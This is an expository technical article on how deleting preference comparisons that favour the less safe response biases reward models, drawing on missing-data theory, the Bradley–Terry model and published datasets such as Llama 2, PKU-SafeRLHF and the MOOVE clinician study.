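# Selection bias in reward models when comparisons favouring the less safe response are dropped

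## Preference comparisons, the deletion rule and data missing because of their value

A reward model scores a language model's responses. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person reads two responses to one prompt and marks the better one. Training adjusts the model to score preferred responses higher than rejected ones. The scores then guide the further training of a chatbot, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In safety work, each response is often also labelled safe or unsafe, and people sometimes prefer an unsafe response to a safe one. Some curators delete these comparisons before training, as Touvron, Martin and colleagues did in *Llama 2* (2023). Deleting comparisons based on the preference they record is a form of selection bias.

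In a hypothetical example, a user who has taken a prescribed sleeping pill for two months asks a chatbot how to stop taking it without going back to the doctor. A cautious response warns that stopping suddenly can be dangerous and refers the user to a pharmacist. A detailed response gives a week-by-week schedule of smaller doses and lists the withdrawal symptoms to watch for. The safety guidelines count personal dosing instructions as unsafe, so the detailed response is labelled "unsafe" and the cautious one "safe". The annotator prefers the detailed response because it answers the question. The curator's script then drops the comparison because the preferred response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe. If the annotator had preferred the cautious response, the same prompt and responses would have stayed in the training set.

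### How comparisons train a reward model

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction. Engineers take a language model and add a small linear layer, which turns the model's internal state at the end of a response into a single number, the reward. To connect rewards with choices they need an assumption about how people choose, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each item i a positive strength s_i and supposes that a judge prefers i to j with probability s_i / (s_i + s_j). If the strength is written as s_i = exp(r_i), so that the score r_i can be any number at all, this becomes

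P(i preferred to j) = σ(r_i − r_j), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time, and a response that leads by 2 wins about 88% of the time. Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising the average of

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ),

where x is the prompt, y_c the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. If the chosen response leads by 2, the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13.

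Minority votes limit the reward gap between two answers. Suppose 100 annotators compare the two answers about the sleeping pill and 70 prefer the cautious one. Let Δ be the reward of the cautious answer minus that of the detailed one. The average loss is −0.7 log σ(Δ) − 0.3 log σ(−Δ), which is smallest when σ(Δ) = 0.7, or Δ ≈ 0.85. The 70 votes increase the gap and the 30 reduce it. In real datasets a pair may get only one vote, but the network pools similar pairs, so the votes have the same opposing effects.

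The loss depends only on differences between scores, so, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. If r(x, y) is replaced by r(x, y) + c(x), then c(x) cancels. The comparisons therefore train a reward model on how much better the cautious answer is than the detailed one for this question, but they don't directly train it on whether a good answer on sleeping pills deserves a higher score than a good answer on tax returns. How a trained network scores answers to different prompts relative to each other comes from its architecture and the way it generalises.

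People's choices only approximately follow the Bradley–Terry model. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people judge pairs of chatbot answers, and found cycles larger than sampling noise would produce. A cycle is a pattern such as A over B, B over C and C over A or, more generally, any set of preferences whose log-odds do not sum to zero around a loop. A model that gives each answer a single score cannot reproduce a cycle. The deletion rule causes a different problem, which would arise even if every annotator followed Bradley–Terry exactly.

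### Mixed pairs and the one-sided filter

Two responses to one prompt form a *mixed pair* if one is labelled safe and the other unsafe, and a *matched pair* if both have the same label. A *reversed comparison* is a mixed pair in which the annotator preferred the unsafe response. For a mixed pair z, the *reward gap* Δ(z) is the safe response's reward minus the unsafe response's, and the *safe-preference probability* p(z) is the chance that an annotator prefers the safe response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, p(z) = σ(Δ(z)).

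Reversed comparisons can exist only because the safety label and the preference are separate judgements. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset that records the two separately, with safety labels for 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, covering 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity, and 166,800 preference comparisons. Some of the preferences record which answer is more helpful, some record which is less harmful, and some record a single overall choice in which the annotator makes the trade-off. The frequency and meaning of reversed comparisons depend largely on which of these questions the annotator was answering. The earlier dataset *BeaverTails* (2023) defines helpfulness independently of harmlessness, so a thorough step-by-step answer to a harmful question can rank as the more helpful one, and a reversed comparison of this kind follows the instructions.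 If an annotator asked to pick the less harmful answer picks the one labelled unsafe, either the choice or the label is probably wrong.

The *one-sided filter* deletes every reversed comparison and keeps everything else. Let D = 1 for a mixed pair and D = 0 for a matched one. Let Y = 1 if the annotator preferred the safe response, and R = 1 if the comparison stays in the data. Then

R = 1 − D(1 − Y).

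| Comparison | D | Y | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pair, whichever response won | 0 | no bearing | 1 |
| Mixed pair, safe response preferred | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed pair, unsafe response preferred | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For mixed pairs, the formula reduces to R = Y. The *deletion rate* q is the share of mixed pairs that the filter removes, which equals the average of 1 − p(z) over all mixed pairs that annotators judged.

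### Why the deletion is not random

Statisticians classify missing data by what the missingness depends on. According to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), analysts before 1976 commonly assumed that values went missing totally at random. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) gave the weakest general conditions under which ignoring the process that removed the data always leads to correct inferences. The now standard three-way classification grew out of that paper. Rubin did not use the phrase "missing completely at random" in it, as Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) note in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, but Little and Rubin used the phrase in later writing.

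Data are *missing completely at random* (MCAR) when the chance of being missing depends on nothing in the data. For example, a curator with too many comparisons for the computing budget might discard a random tenth of them. The remaining comparisons are a random sample of the original set.

Data are *missing at random* (MAR) when the chance that a value is missing may depend on the observed data but, given those data, does not depend on the missing value. This condition is weaker than the name suggests. Suppose a company sends a random 80% of its medical prompts and a random 20% of its cooking prompts to annotators. Most cooking preferences are missing, but the labelled cooking comparisons are still a fair sample of all cooking comparisons. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) treats using observed features to choose which AI outputs get a label as a case of MAR. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues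 (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, make the same assumption for leaderboards that rank language models by human votes, which lets them estimate the preference probability for a prompt from the votes they have for it.

Data are *missing not at random* (MNAR) when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for everything observed. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012) reports a survey that asked users of the LaunchCast music service how often they rated a song, given how much they liked it. Their answers depended on how much they liked the song. An analyst who averages the recorded ratings will therefore misjudge how much people like the songs they didn't rate.

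The one-sided filter is MNAR, and the check takes one line. For a mixed pair z,

P(R = 1 | z, Y = 1) = 1 and P(R = 1 | z, Y = 0) = 0.

Even with z fixed, which includes the prompt, the two responses and the two safety labels, the filter keeps a mixed pair with probability one if the annotator prefers the safer response and zero if the annotator prefers the less safe one. This is MNAR in its most extreme form. People who dislike a song may rate it less often, but some still do, and their ratings carry information about the missing ones. The filter, by contrast, removes every mixed pair in which the annotator preferred the less safe response. Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, state the assumption that there must be a positive chance of observing the complete record, whatever values the variables take. That assumption fails here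 because a comparison favouring the less safe response has no chance of being observed. Frauen and colleagues use a weaker version, which requires only that each pair have some chance of selection given the prompt. The filter can satisfy this version because it keeps a mixed pair with probability p(z), but it still violates MAR.

Mathur and colleagues also stress that MAR and MNAR are relative to a chosen set of variables, and analysts often hope to make MAR hold by adding variables. Adding variables such as the annotator's experience or the time spent on the comparison would not help here. Because R = Y among mixed pairs, R can be independent of Y given the added variables only if those variables already determine Y, in which case they effectively duplicate the deleted label.

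Seaman and colleagues distinguish two definitions of "missing at random". Rubin's requires the condition to hold only for the pattern of missingness that actually occurred, while most later authors require it for every pattern that could have occurred. If every annotator preferred the safe response in every mixed pair one week, the filter would delete nothing. That week's data would be missing at random by Rubin's definition, because nothing is missing, but not by the stricter one, because the filter would have deleted any comparison that favoured the less safe response. The stricter definition is the right one for a curator who runs the same script every week, and it is the one that guarantees an estimate converges to the truth as data accumulate.

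### Lost labels and lost records

The script usually removes the entire row, including the prompt and the responses, rather than only the annotator's choice. Statisticians call this *truncation*. *Linear Regression with Unknown Truncation Beyond Gaussian Features* (Kouridakis, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a "survival set" of outcomes: a sample enters the data if its outcome falls inside the set, and otherwise no trace of it remains. The paper's example is a study by Hausman and Wise of how education affects earnings, which used a survey that left out families above an income limit. Ordinary regression on such data gives biased estimates because the educated people in the sample are the ones who happened to earn little. The one-sided filter is more restrictive than the income limit because its survival set for mixed pairs contains a single outcome, Y = 1. Methods for truncated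 regression rely on variation in the remaining outcomes. Incomes below the limit still vary, but the surviving mixed pairs all have the same outcome.

In the milder situation, which Daskalakis, Tzamos and colleagues (2020) call censoring in *Computationally and Statistically Efficient Truncated Regression*, the analyst keeps the inputs of the samples whose outcomes are missing. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of the Mean of a Function* (2026) explains the difference for survey nonresponse: the analyst knows that a missing value lies outside the observed set under censoring, but knows nothing about it under truncation. Knowing that an income lies outside the set still leaves a range of possible values. A preference between two responses has only two possible values, so ruling out one leaves the other. If a curator keeps the prompt and both responses of every mixed pair and blanks the choice in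 the reversed ones, each blank means that the annotator preferred the unsafe response, so no information is lost.

This works only if nothing else produces blanks. Annotators also skip questions and declare ties, and quality checks remove careless work. If these rows look the same as filtered ones, a blank could have any of these causes. A column recording the reason for each deletion would distinguish them.

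Suppose annotators judge 1,000 mixed pairs. Half come from clearly dangerous requests, where 95% of choices favour the safe response, and half from borderline medical questions, where 70% do. The filter removes 25 comparisons from the dangerous half and 150 from the medical half, so q is 17.5%. If the dataset keeps a blank for each deleted comparison, an analyst can count the blanks in each half and recover 95% and 70% exactly. If it keeps only the total number of deletions, the analyst can recover q but not where the deletions fell. If it keeps neither, 825 mixed pairs remain, all won by the safe response, and the labels no longer distinguish the dangerous requests from the medical ones. The medical share of the mixed pairs also falls from 50% to 42%, because each pair survives with probability p(z). Truncation therefore hides disagreement and also underrepresents the questions on which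 people disagree most.

### What a curator may want to estimate

Bias is a systematic difference between an estimate and its target, so whether any of this counts as bias depends on what the reward model is meant to estimate. Curators have at least three different targets in mind and often do not say which one they mean.

One target is what annotators preferred, which for a mixed pair is p(z). Using it does not require assuming that the annotators were right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgements that people make under instructions and time pressure, and notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree. Predicting what users will choose, or measuring how far users and a safety policy diverge, requires p(z). For these purposes, every deleted comparison was a correct measurement, and the filtered data are wrong wherever p(z) is below one.

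Another target is what annotators would prefer if they made no mistakes. Xing calls the underlying quantity *deliberative reward*, the evaluation a person would give after processing all the relevant information under the intended criterion. In Xing's model the log-odds of the observed choice are η + βΔ*, where Δ* is the deliberative difference between the responses, β measures attention, and η captures habits such as a liking for confident or familiar-looking answers. Suppose the schedule for the sleeping pill has a serious flaw: it cuts the dose too fast in the third week. An annotator with two minutes and no knowledge of pharmacology will miss this, so β is close to zero and the choice depends mostly on η. Deleting that comparison brings the data nearer to the target. But if the schedule is sound, and an annotator chose it after reading it closely and judging the safety label too strict,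 deleting the comparison moves the data further from the target. Even if every comparison favouring the less safe response were a mistake, the filter would correct mistakes in only one direction, because it keeps the choices of annotators who prefer the cautious answer without reading either one.

The remaining target is the ranking that a written safety policy prescribes. The annotation guidelines of *Safe RLHF* (2023) define an answer as harmless if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. If the policy adds that a harmless answer always outranks a harmful one, the safety labels determine the winner of every mixed pair, whichever answer the annotator preferred. Under this target, the mixed pairs that survive the filter are all correct if their safety labels are. The filter still skews the mix of questions, and it also wastes data, since a curator could keep each reversed comparison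 and swap its winner and loser. Similarly, a baseline in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) labels the harmless answer the winner when only one is harmless, and the more helpful answer the winner when both are. Such a policy gives an order but no probabilities, so it does not determine how large the reward gap in a mixed pair should be.

The targets differ for the borderline medical pairs, where 70% of annotators preferred the safe response. Suppose half of the other 30% would change their minds after a careful second look, and nobody would switch the other way. The share favouring the safe response should then be 70% for a curator who wants the preferences as given, 85% for one who wants them free of mistakes, and 100% for one who wants the policy. In the filtered data the share is 100%, which is off by 30 points, 15 points or nothing, depending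 on the target. Touvron and colleagues justify their rule by the belief that safer responses are "better/preferred by humans", a phrase that combines targets that can differ by this much. A curator could not work out the 85% from the comparisons alone, even with every deleted row restored. Xing proves that choice probabilities alone cannot separate reward from attention and habit, because for any proposed set of rewards some pattern of habits produces exactly the same choices. To learn how many of the 30% would change their minds, someone has to ask them again, giving them more time or better information.

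## How curators apply the rule and how many comparisons it removes

Touvron and colleagues at Meta gave the clearest published account of the one-sided filter in 2023, when they described how they trained the chat version of Llama 2. Annotators wrote a prompt, had to choose between responses from two variants of the model, and rated how strongly they preferred their choice on four levels, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta collected the comparisons in two streams with separate guidelines. The helpfulness stream covered how well a response gives users what they asked for. For the safety stream, Meta instructed annotators to concentrate on adversarial prompts, which are meant to draw a harmful answer out of the model. The team gave detailed bomb-making instructions as an example of a response that could be helpful but unsafe.

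### What the Llama 2 team left out

Meta recorded safety labels only in the safety stream. In 18% of those comparisons the preferred response was safe and the other was unsafe, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. Meta left out all comparisons in which an unsafe response was preferred to a safe one, because it believed that people prefer safer responses.

Touvron and colleagues do not report how many comparisons they excluded, and readers cannot calculate the number from the three shares, which add up to 100% and so describe only the data that remained. Of every 1,000 remaining comparisons, 180 were mixed pairs in which the safe response won. The published shares would be the same whether the rule had removed 5% of the original mixed pairs (about 9 for every 1,000 comparisons that remained) or 30% (about 77).

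It is also unclear whether the team deleted these comparisons afterwards or stopped annotators from entering them. If they deleted them afterwards, every remaining row records an annotator's real choice. But they describe the safety label as sorting responses into one of three categories, and a form with only those categories would have had no place for a reversed comparison. An annotator who preferred the unsafe response would then have had to pick the safe one anyway, change a safety label or abandon the prompt. Picking the safe one adds a false preference to the 18%, and changing a label moves a mixed pair into one of the matched groups. In both cases the comparison stays in the data with an error, but an analyst who assumes truncation will look for missing comparisons instead.

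Meta's reward models learned from other data as well as the filtered comparisons. Meta trained separate models for safety and helpfulness because it is hard for one model to do well on both.

| Reward model | Main data | Added data |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | All of Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons | Helpfulness comparisons from Meta and open datasets, making up 10% of the mix |
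| Helpfulness | All of Meta's helpfulness comparisons | An equal amount sampled from Meta's safety comparisons and open datasets |

Touvron and colleagues report applying the exclusion only to their own safety comparisons. Meta's helpfulness comparisons had no safety labels, so the rule could not have been applied to them. When a helpfulness annotator preferred a detailed, risky answer to a cautious one, that preference was recorded, and some of these comparisons may have reached the safety reward model through the 10% of its training data that came from helpfulness comparisons. Touvron and colleagues found that this 10% especially improved accuracy on pairs in which both responses were safe. The helpfulness model was also trained on a sample of the safety comparisons, in which the safe response had won every pair that contained one safe and one unsafe response.

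Anthropic, another AI developer, collected its 43,966 harmlessness comparisons by asking a different question. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chose the *more harmful* of two responses, so the other response counts as the better one. A worker who forgot this and chose the better response would have reversed the comparison. Anthropic's researchers noticed another drawback after they had trained a model too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. Comparisons that identify the worse response contain few examples of an excellent reply to a harmful request, so collecting more of them would not have helped. The researchers planned to ask for the best possible response in future, hoping that models would learn something subtler than shutting down the conversation.

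### Pairs built so that the safe response wins

When a developer generates one response to win and another to lose, no annotator chooses between them, so the rule has nothing to remove. *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA's technical report on a language model it released in December 2025, describes such a pipeline. For each harmful prompt, the engineers generate candidate responses with five open models, filter them, and randomly pick a safe response as the winner and a harmful one as the loser. They obtain the harmful responses either by wrapping the prompt in a jailbreak template (wording designed to get past a model's safety training) or by sending the prompt unchanged and using a moderation classifier to pick out harmful outputs.

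The safe response wins every mixed pair, as it would after one-sided filtering, but here the labels were set by policy and nobody compared the two responses. This means no judgments favouring the less safe response were dropped, and there is no deletion rate to estimate. Someone who reads the labels as evidence of what people prefer would make the same mistake as with filtered data, though NVIDIA does not present them that way.

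NVIDIA's blend also contains pairs that penalise *over-refusal*, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For a safe prompt, the winner is an ordinary answer that the classifier labelled safe, and the loser is a refusal that the engineers produced with a template. Neither response is unsafe, so these are matched pairs, and they train the reward model to score some refusals low. Meta's both-safe pairs (47%) could have had the same effect, but only where one of the two sampled responses was an unnecessary refusal.

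The over-refusal pairs cannot include a case in which a useful but less safe response beats a safer one. If NVIDIA's pipeline classifies the sleeping-pill question as harmful, a safe reply wins. If it classifies the question as safe, an answer beats a refusal, but the answer must still pass the moderation classifier. A week-by-week dosing schedule that the classifier flags cannot win in either case. Annotators still disagree about this question, but the engineers settle the disagreement earlier, when they sort the prompts and set the classifier.

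NVIDIA's reward model is a *generative reward model* rather than a Bradley–Terry model. It is a language model that reasons in words about two responses, gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and then gives a ranking score from 1 to 6. Training penalises the distance between these scores and the reference scores. Because helpfulness is scored from 1 to 5, a safe response can outscore an unsafe one by at most four points, however one-sided the training pairs are. The training data combined the safety blend with HelpSteer3 (a dataset of human preferences) and human votes from Chatbot Arena. NVIDIA reports no safety exclusion for either of the last two.

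Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) had earlier used a similar rule in *Skywork-Reward* to build safety pairs from WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and benign prompts with refusals and compliant answers. They preferred refusals on harmful prompts and compliance on benign ones. An early version of their reward model already handled the ordinary pairs well, so they dropped those and trained on the adversarial ones. This reduced the model's general ability more than it improved safety. They then kept only the adversarial pairs that the early version had ranked correctly, which raised the safety scores with almost no loss elsewhere. WildGuardMix supplied 6,709 of the 81,973 pairs in the final dataset.

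This filter also removes disagreement, but between the labelling rule and a reward model. It drops a pair if the early model preferred either a harmful answer or an unnecessary refusal. The early model's ranking depends only on the text, so anyone who has that model and the original pairs can recompute which pairs were dropped, which isn't possible with a person's vote. A more recent dataset, described in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026), is filtered more strictly than Meta's. It keeps only pairs with a safe winner and an unsafe loser, which removes the matched pairs as well.

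### How often people prefer the less safe response

Meta published neither the original number of mixed pairs nor the deletion rate q, so anyone estimating q has to use datasets that kept the comparisons favouring the less safe response.

The best recent evidence is about medicine. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 comparisons that more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries made on a platform called MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation). The clinicians saw two answers to a clinical question without knowing which of 13 language models had written them, and chose the better one. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, where a negative score means that the answer is misleading or clinically unsafe. Since the same clinician gave the preference and the scores, the researchers could check one against the other.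 For each criterion k they computed

Δ_k = s_k(chosen) − s_k(rejected),

where s_k is the score. The *safety contradiction rate* is the share of comparisons with Δ_k < 0, in which the clinician chose the answer that he or she had scored lower. The *safety non-informativeness rate* is the share with Δ_k ≤ 0, which also counts every tie. Both come from a subset of 5,168 comparisons with complete records. The last two columns below follow from the published rates by arithmetic.

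| Criterion | Comparisons | Chosen answer scored lower | Chosen answer scored no higher | Tied | Scored lower, as a share of untied comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 5,162 | 4.0% | 46.0% | 42.0% | 6.9% |
| Accuracy | 5,164 | 2.1% | 39.0% | 36.9% | 3.3% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 3,807 | 4.0% | 45.3% | 41.3% | 6.8% |
| Clinical reasoning | 3,812 | 2.4% | 41.5% | 39.1% | 3.9% |

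Most of the 46% are cases in which the clinician thought both answers equally harmless and chose on other grounds. The figure is more than eleven times the share of clinicians who preferred the more harmful answer. The study also reports that 19.8% of votes went to an answer with no advantage on any of the safety criteria, which likewise includes answers that tied on all of them.

The 6.9% figure is the most useful for the one-sided filter because a tied pair has no safer response that could lose, but it is only a rough estimate of q. Two answers scored +1 and +2 for harmlessness are untied, but both are acceptable and would count as a matched pair under a safety label. Clinicians may be less willing to overlook a difference between a safe answer and a dangerous one, which would make q lower for true mixed pairs. On the other hand, someone who has just chosen an answer may score it generously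 to match, which would hide some contradictions. Clinicians also notice medical dangers that an ordinary annotator would miss. If a rate of 6.9% applied to Llama 2, Meta would have excluded about 13 comparisons for every 1,000 it kept.

The share of pairs that are mixed varies at least as much as q does. In the MOOVE data, 0.5% of answers in endocrinology failed on accuracy or harmlessness, compared with 38.2% in pathology and 89.9% for questions about electrocardiograms. If a share f of answers is unsafe and the two answers in a pair fail independently, a share 2f(1 − f) of pairs is mixed. That gives about 1% for endocrinology, 47% for pathology and 18% for electrocardiograms, where most pairs would consist of two failing answers. If q were the same in all three, the filter would therefore remove a much larger share of pairs in pathology than in the other two. Answers to the same question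 probably tend to fail together, which would make all three shares of mixed pairs smaller.

*Helpful or Safe?* used existing reward models to rescore 500 random pairs from UltraFeedback, an open preference dataset that developers have used to train chatbots such as Zephyr-7B and Tülu 3. Two general-purpose scorers agreed with the dataset's choice of winner in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs. A scorer trained on the safety labels of BeaverTails agreed in only 45.2%, so it rated UltraFeedback's winner as the less safe response in more than half of the pairs. That share is not an estimate of q, because the scorer ranks every pair, including two harmless answers about cooking, and a tiny difference in score counts as much as a large one. The finding does make it doubtful that safer responses are generally preferred, at least for everyday prompts and by the standard of one automatic scorer.

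PKU-SafeRLHF comes closest to allowing a direct count, because Ji and colleagues recorded safety labels and preferences separately. To find q, an analyst would select the mixed pairs and count how often the unsafe answer won. But there are at least two such counts, because a pair can have different winners for helpfulness and harmlessness. For the sleeping-pill question, the dosing schedule might win on helpfulness and the cautious answer on harmlessness, so a filter would delete the pair if it used the helpfulness ranking but keep it if it used the harmlessness ranking. The dataset's single overall preferences would give a third count.

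The helpfulness count would be of little use for Llama 2, whose safety annotators worked under safety guidelines. It would also depend heavily on the prompts. Language models wrote more than three quarters of the prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF, and the team asked for prompts in every category of harm and at every level of severity. Thorough answers to such prompts are very often unsafe, so conflicts between helpfulness and safety should be far more common than in ordinary conversation. The severity levels would make the count more informative. Minor harm is short-lived and people recover from it without outside help, while severe harm affects whole groups and takes national or international resources to repair. A curator might reasonably treat votes for answers with minor and severe risks differently, but a filter based on a yes-or-no safety label treats them alike.

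### Why annotators choose the less safe response

Some of these votes are mistakes, and people often disagree about which answer is safer. *Safe RLHF* reports that crowdworkers agreed with one another 66.53% of the time when they ranked answers by safety and 69.00% when they ranked them by helpfulness. If a share p of workers favours one answer, two workers pick the same answer with probability p² + (1 − p)². Assuming the 66.53% measures this probability, it corresponds to a split of about 79 to 21 if every pair is equally contentious. If workers are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the average minority is about 33%. So between a fifth and a third of safety votes go against the majority view of the pair.

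That is far above the contradiction rates in the MOOVE study, but the two results are compatible. Elhassan and colleagues compared each clinician's preferences with the same clinician's scores, whereas the crowdworker result depends on agreement between different people. The crowdworkers also ranked pairs of two safe or two unsafe answers, where neither answer may be clearly better. A curator should therefore see fairly few reversed comparisons when one person supplies both the preference and the safety label. When the label comes from somebody else, any disagreement between the two people about what is safe can produce a reversed comparison, even if both are careful.

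Unclear instructions add to this. When the workers in *Safe RLHF* had to give a single overall preference, agreement fell to 61.65%. Two workers can agree that the dosing schedule is more useful and more dangerous but disagree about which answer is better overall, because nobody has told them how much risk to accept for a given amount of usefulness. Neither is mistaken, but the filter keeps only the vote of the worker who gave more weight to the risk.

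In other cases the annotator is right and the safety label is wrong, or at least open to dispute. *CourtGuard* (2026), which tests a system for applying written safety policies, judged PKU-SafeRLHF answers by stricter rules, and some of the labels changed. Most of the affected answers were borderline and gave relevant facts in a neutral tone. The original labels are based on whether the response itself avoids enabling harm, while the stricter rules also prohibit facts that somebody could misuse. The study attributes the changes to this difference in standards, not random noise. Kumar and colleagues give a more extreme example in passing, in which a model judge classed 82.2% of PKU-SafeRLHF's safer-ranked answers as unsafe. A pair can thus be mixed under one policy and matched under another, and the same vote is a reversed comparison only under the first.

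Ordinary classification errors have a similar effect. Ji and colleagues trained a moderation model that labels answers with 93% accuracy and wrongly flags 7.65% of the safe ones. If a curator runs a classifier with this false-positive rate on 1,000 pairs in which both answers are safe, and its errors are independent, about 141 pairs will have exactly one flagged answer and will look mixed. The annotators had no safety reason to avoid the flagged answer, so they will have preferred it about half the time, and the filter will delete about 70 sound comparisons. It would delete more if the classifier tended to flag detailed answers and annotators tended to prefer them.

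People do seem to prefer longer answers, since the winning answers in the MOOVE data were longer than the losing ones. Longer answers were also scored as failing on harmlessness more often, at 49.67% against 22.59% for shorter ones. Hard cases probably account for part of this, because longer questions had higher failure rates too. But an answer that gives doses and dates can also be wrong in more ways than one that refers the patient to a doctor, and it is more useful to the person asking.

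Elhassan and colleagues tried to measure how much such features matter by predicting the clinicians' choices from different sets of information. They measured fit with McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 when the information doesn't improve the predictions and approaches 1 as the predictions become perfect. The value was 0.551 using scores for accuracy and harmlessness, 0.588 using length, clarity and completeness, and 0.731 using all the features. They conclude that length, clarity and completeness, which they call surface features, explain slightly more of the preferences than safety does.

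The numbers support a weaker conclusion. The two sets' separate values add up to far more than the combined 0.731, so the sets overlap heavily, and the difference of 0.037 between them is small. Calling completeness a surface feature of a medical answer is also odd. A clinician who prefers the more complete answer may have been swayed by good presentation, or may have judged correctly that the patient needs what the other answer leaves out. Refusals and referrals to other care explained almost nothing (0.0002), but they were rare in the data. The study therefore provides little evidence about how clinicians would choose between a refusal and a risky answer, which is the choice in many of the mixed pairs that a safety filter acts on.

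### The curators' case, and flipping as an alternative

The strongest argument for deletion is that mistakes concentrate in the reversed comparisons. If annotators would, on reflection, prefer the unsafe response in only 1% of 10,000 mixed pairs from clearly dangerous requests, and they click on the wrong response 3% of the time, then 394 comparisons will be reversed, and 297 of those (75%) will be mistakes. The remaining 9,606 will contain only 3 mistakes. The curator can therefore remove almost every mistake by deleting 4% of the data, without paying anyone to recheck the comparisons.

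Meta's circumstances strengthen the argument. Its safety annotators worked under safety guidelines, so a vote for the unsafe response conflicted with their task. Meta also collected separate data on helpfulness and trained a separate reward model on it. The filter kept the matched pairs, in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe, and these made up 82% of the final safety data. A reward model that learned from a few careless votes to score bomb instructions highly could do serious damage once its scores guided a chatbot's training. Losing some honest votes about sleeping pills seems less harmful.

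This depends on how rarely annotators really prefer the unsafe response. With the same 3% of slips, suppose they would on reflection prefer it in 30% of 10,000 borderline pairs. Then 3,120 comparisons will favour the unsafe response, and only 210 of them, about 7%, will be slips. The rule would delete those 210 errors along with 2,910 votes that annotators meant. Where people do prefer safer responses, that preference is a good reason for the rule, but the rule then removes very little. Many deletions in one category of prompts suggest that people don't reliably prefer safer responses there, or that the labels are wrong. Counting the deletions by category before discarding them would take little work, and a curator could then send only the categories with high counts to a second annotator.

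Elhassan and colleagues reversed contradictory votes when ranking models. They first fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the clinicians' votes. Then, wherever a clinician had preferred answer A but scored answer B higher on harmlessness or accuracy, they made B the winner and refitted the model. Between 4.0% and 6.1% of votes meet this condition in the comparisons they analysed for contradictions. The ranking changed materially, with several of the more conservative models moving up and some persuasive but clinically weaker ones moving down. The researchers warn against treating the new order as a safety ranking, because different models answered different questions and some had more of the difficult image-based cases.

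Flipping keeps the question and both answers in the data, so it does not reduce the data on contentious topics as deletion does. But it makes a stronger assumption than deletion, because the curator enters a vote that the clinician did not cast. With two criteria joined by "or", flipping can also defeat its purpose by turning a vote for the less harmful answer into a vote for the more harmful one. Suppose a clinician prefers A, having scored it as less harmful than B but also as slightly less accurate. B is ahead on accuracy, so the flip makes B the winner.

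## What a reward model learns from the filtered comparisons

After one-sided filtering, the safe response wins every remaining mixed pair. When a reward model is trained on these pairs with the usual loss, no finite reward gap between the two responses fits best, so the gap keeps growing for as long as training continues. The model is also skewed because the remaining pairs come disproportionately from questions where most people preferred the safe response anyway.

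### Why the reward gap keeps growing

Training proceeds in small steps, each of which changes the reward gap Δ in the direction that reduces the loss. When the safe response wins a comparison, the loss is −log σ(Δ), and a step raises Δ by an amount proportional to σ(−Δ). When the unsafe response wins, the loss is −log σ(−Δ), and a step lowers Δ by an amount proportional to σ(Δ). If a share p of annotators prefer the safe response, the average push on the gap is

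p σ(−Δ) − (1 − p) σ(Δ) = p − σ(Δ).

The push is zero when σ(Δ) = p, so training settles at the gap that matches the annotators' preferences.

The filter removes the second term. The remaining upward push, σ(−Δ), shrinks as the gap grows but is positive for every finite gap. It is 0.5 when the gap is 0, 0.12 when the gap is 2 and 0.007 when the gap is 5. In the sleeping-pill example, 70 of 100 annotators preferred the cautious answer and the best gap was 0.85. After the filter drops the other 30 votes, the upward push at that gap is still 0.30 per comparison.

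The growth is slow. If Δ starts at zero and follows the push continuously for a time t, it satisfies

Δ + exp(Δ) = t + 1.

The gap is about 2.2 at t = 10, 4.6 at t = 100 and 6.9 at t = 1,000, so training ten times as long adds about 2.3. The safe-preference probability p(z) is not in the equation and affects only how many comparisons remain after filtering, and therefore how soon the gap reaches a given size.

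### Ford's condition and separation

Statisticians encountered this problem in paired-comparison experiments decades ago. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) restates, for sports teams, a theorem that Ford proved in 1957. The Bradley–Terry estimates are all finite if and only if the teams cannot be split into two groups where one group won every game against the other. If such a split exists, raising the strength of every team in the winning group always improves the fit, so no finite set of strengths is best.

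In a reward model, responses take the place of teams, and Ford's condition applies to each prompt separately because responses to different prompts are never compared. After filtering, a prompt's responses can be split into a safe group and an unsafe group, and the safe response won every remaining comparison between them. Ford's condition therefore fails for every prompt that still has a mixed pair, with one safe and one unsafe response. Matched pairs can't fix this because both responses come from the same group.

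*Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives the same condition in terms of a graph, where an arrow runs from one response to another if anyone preferred the first to the second. Once the arbitrary constant is fixed, the estimates are finite and unique if every response can be reached from every other by following the arrows. The filter deletes exactly the arrows that run from unsafe responses to safe ones.

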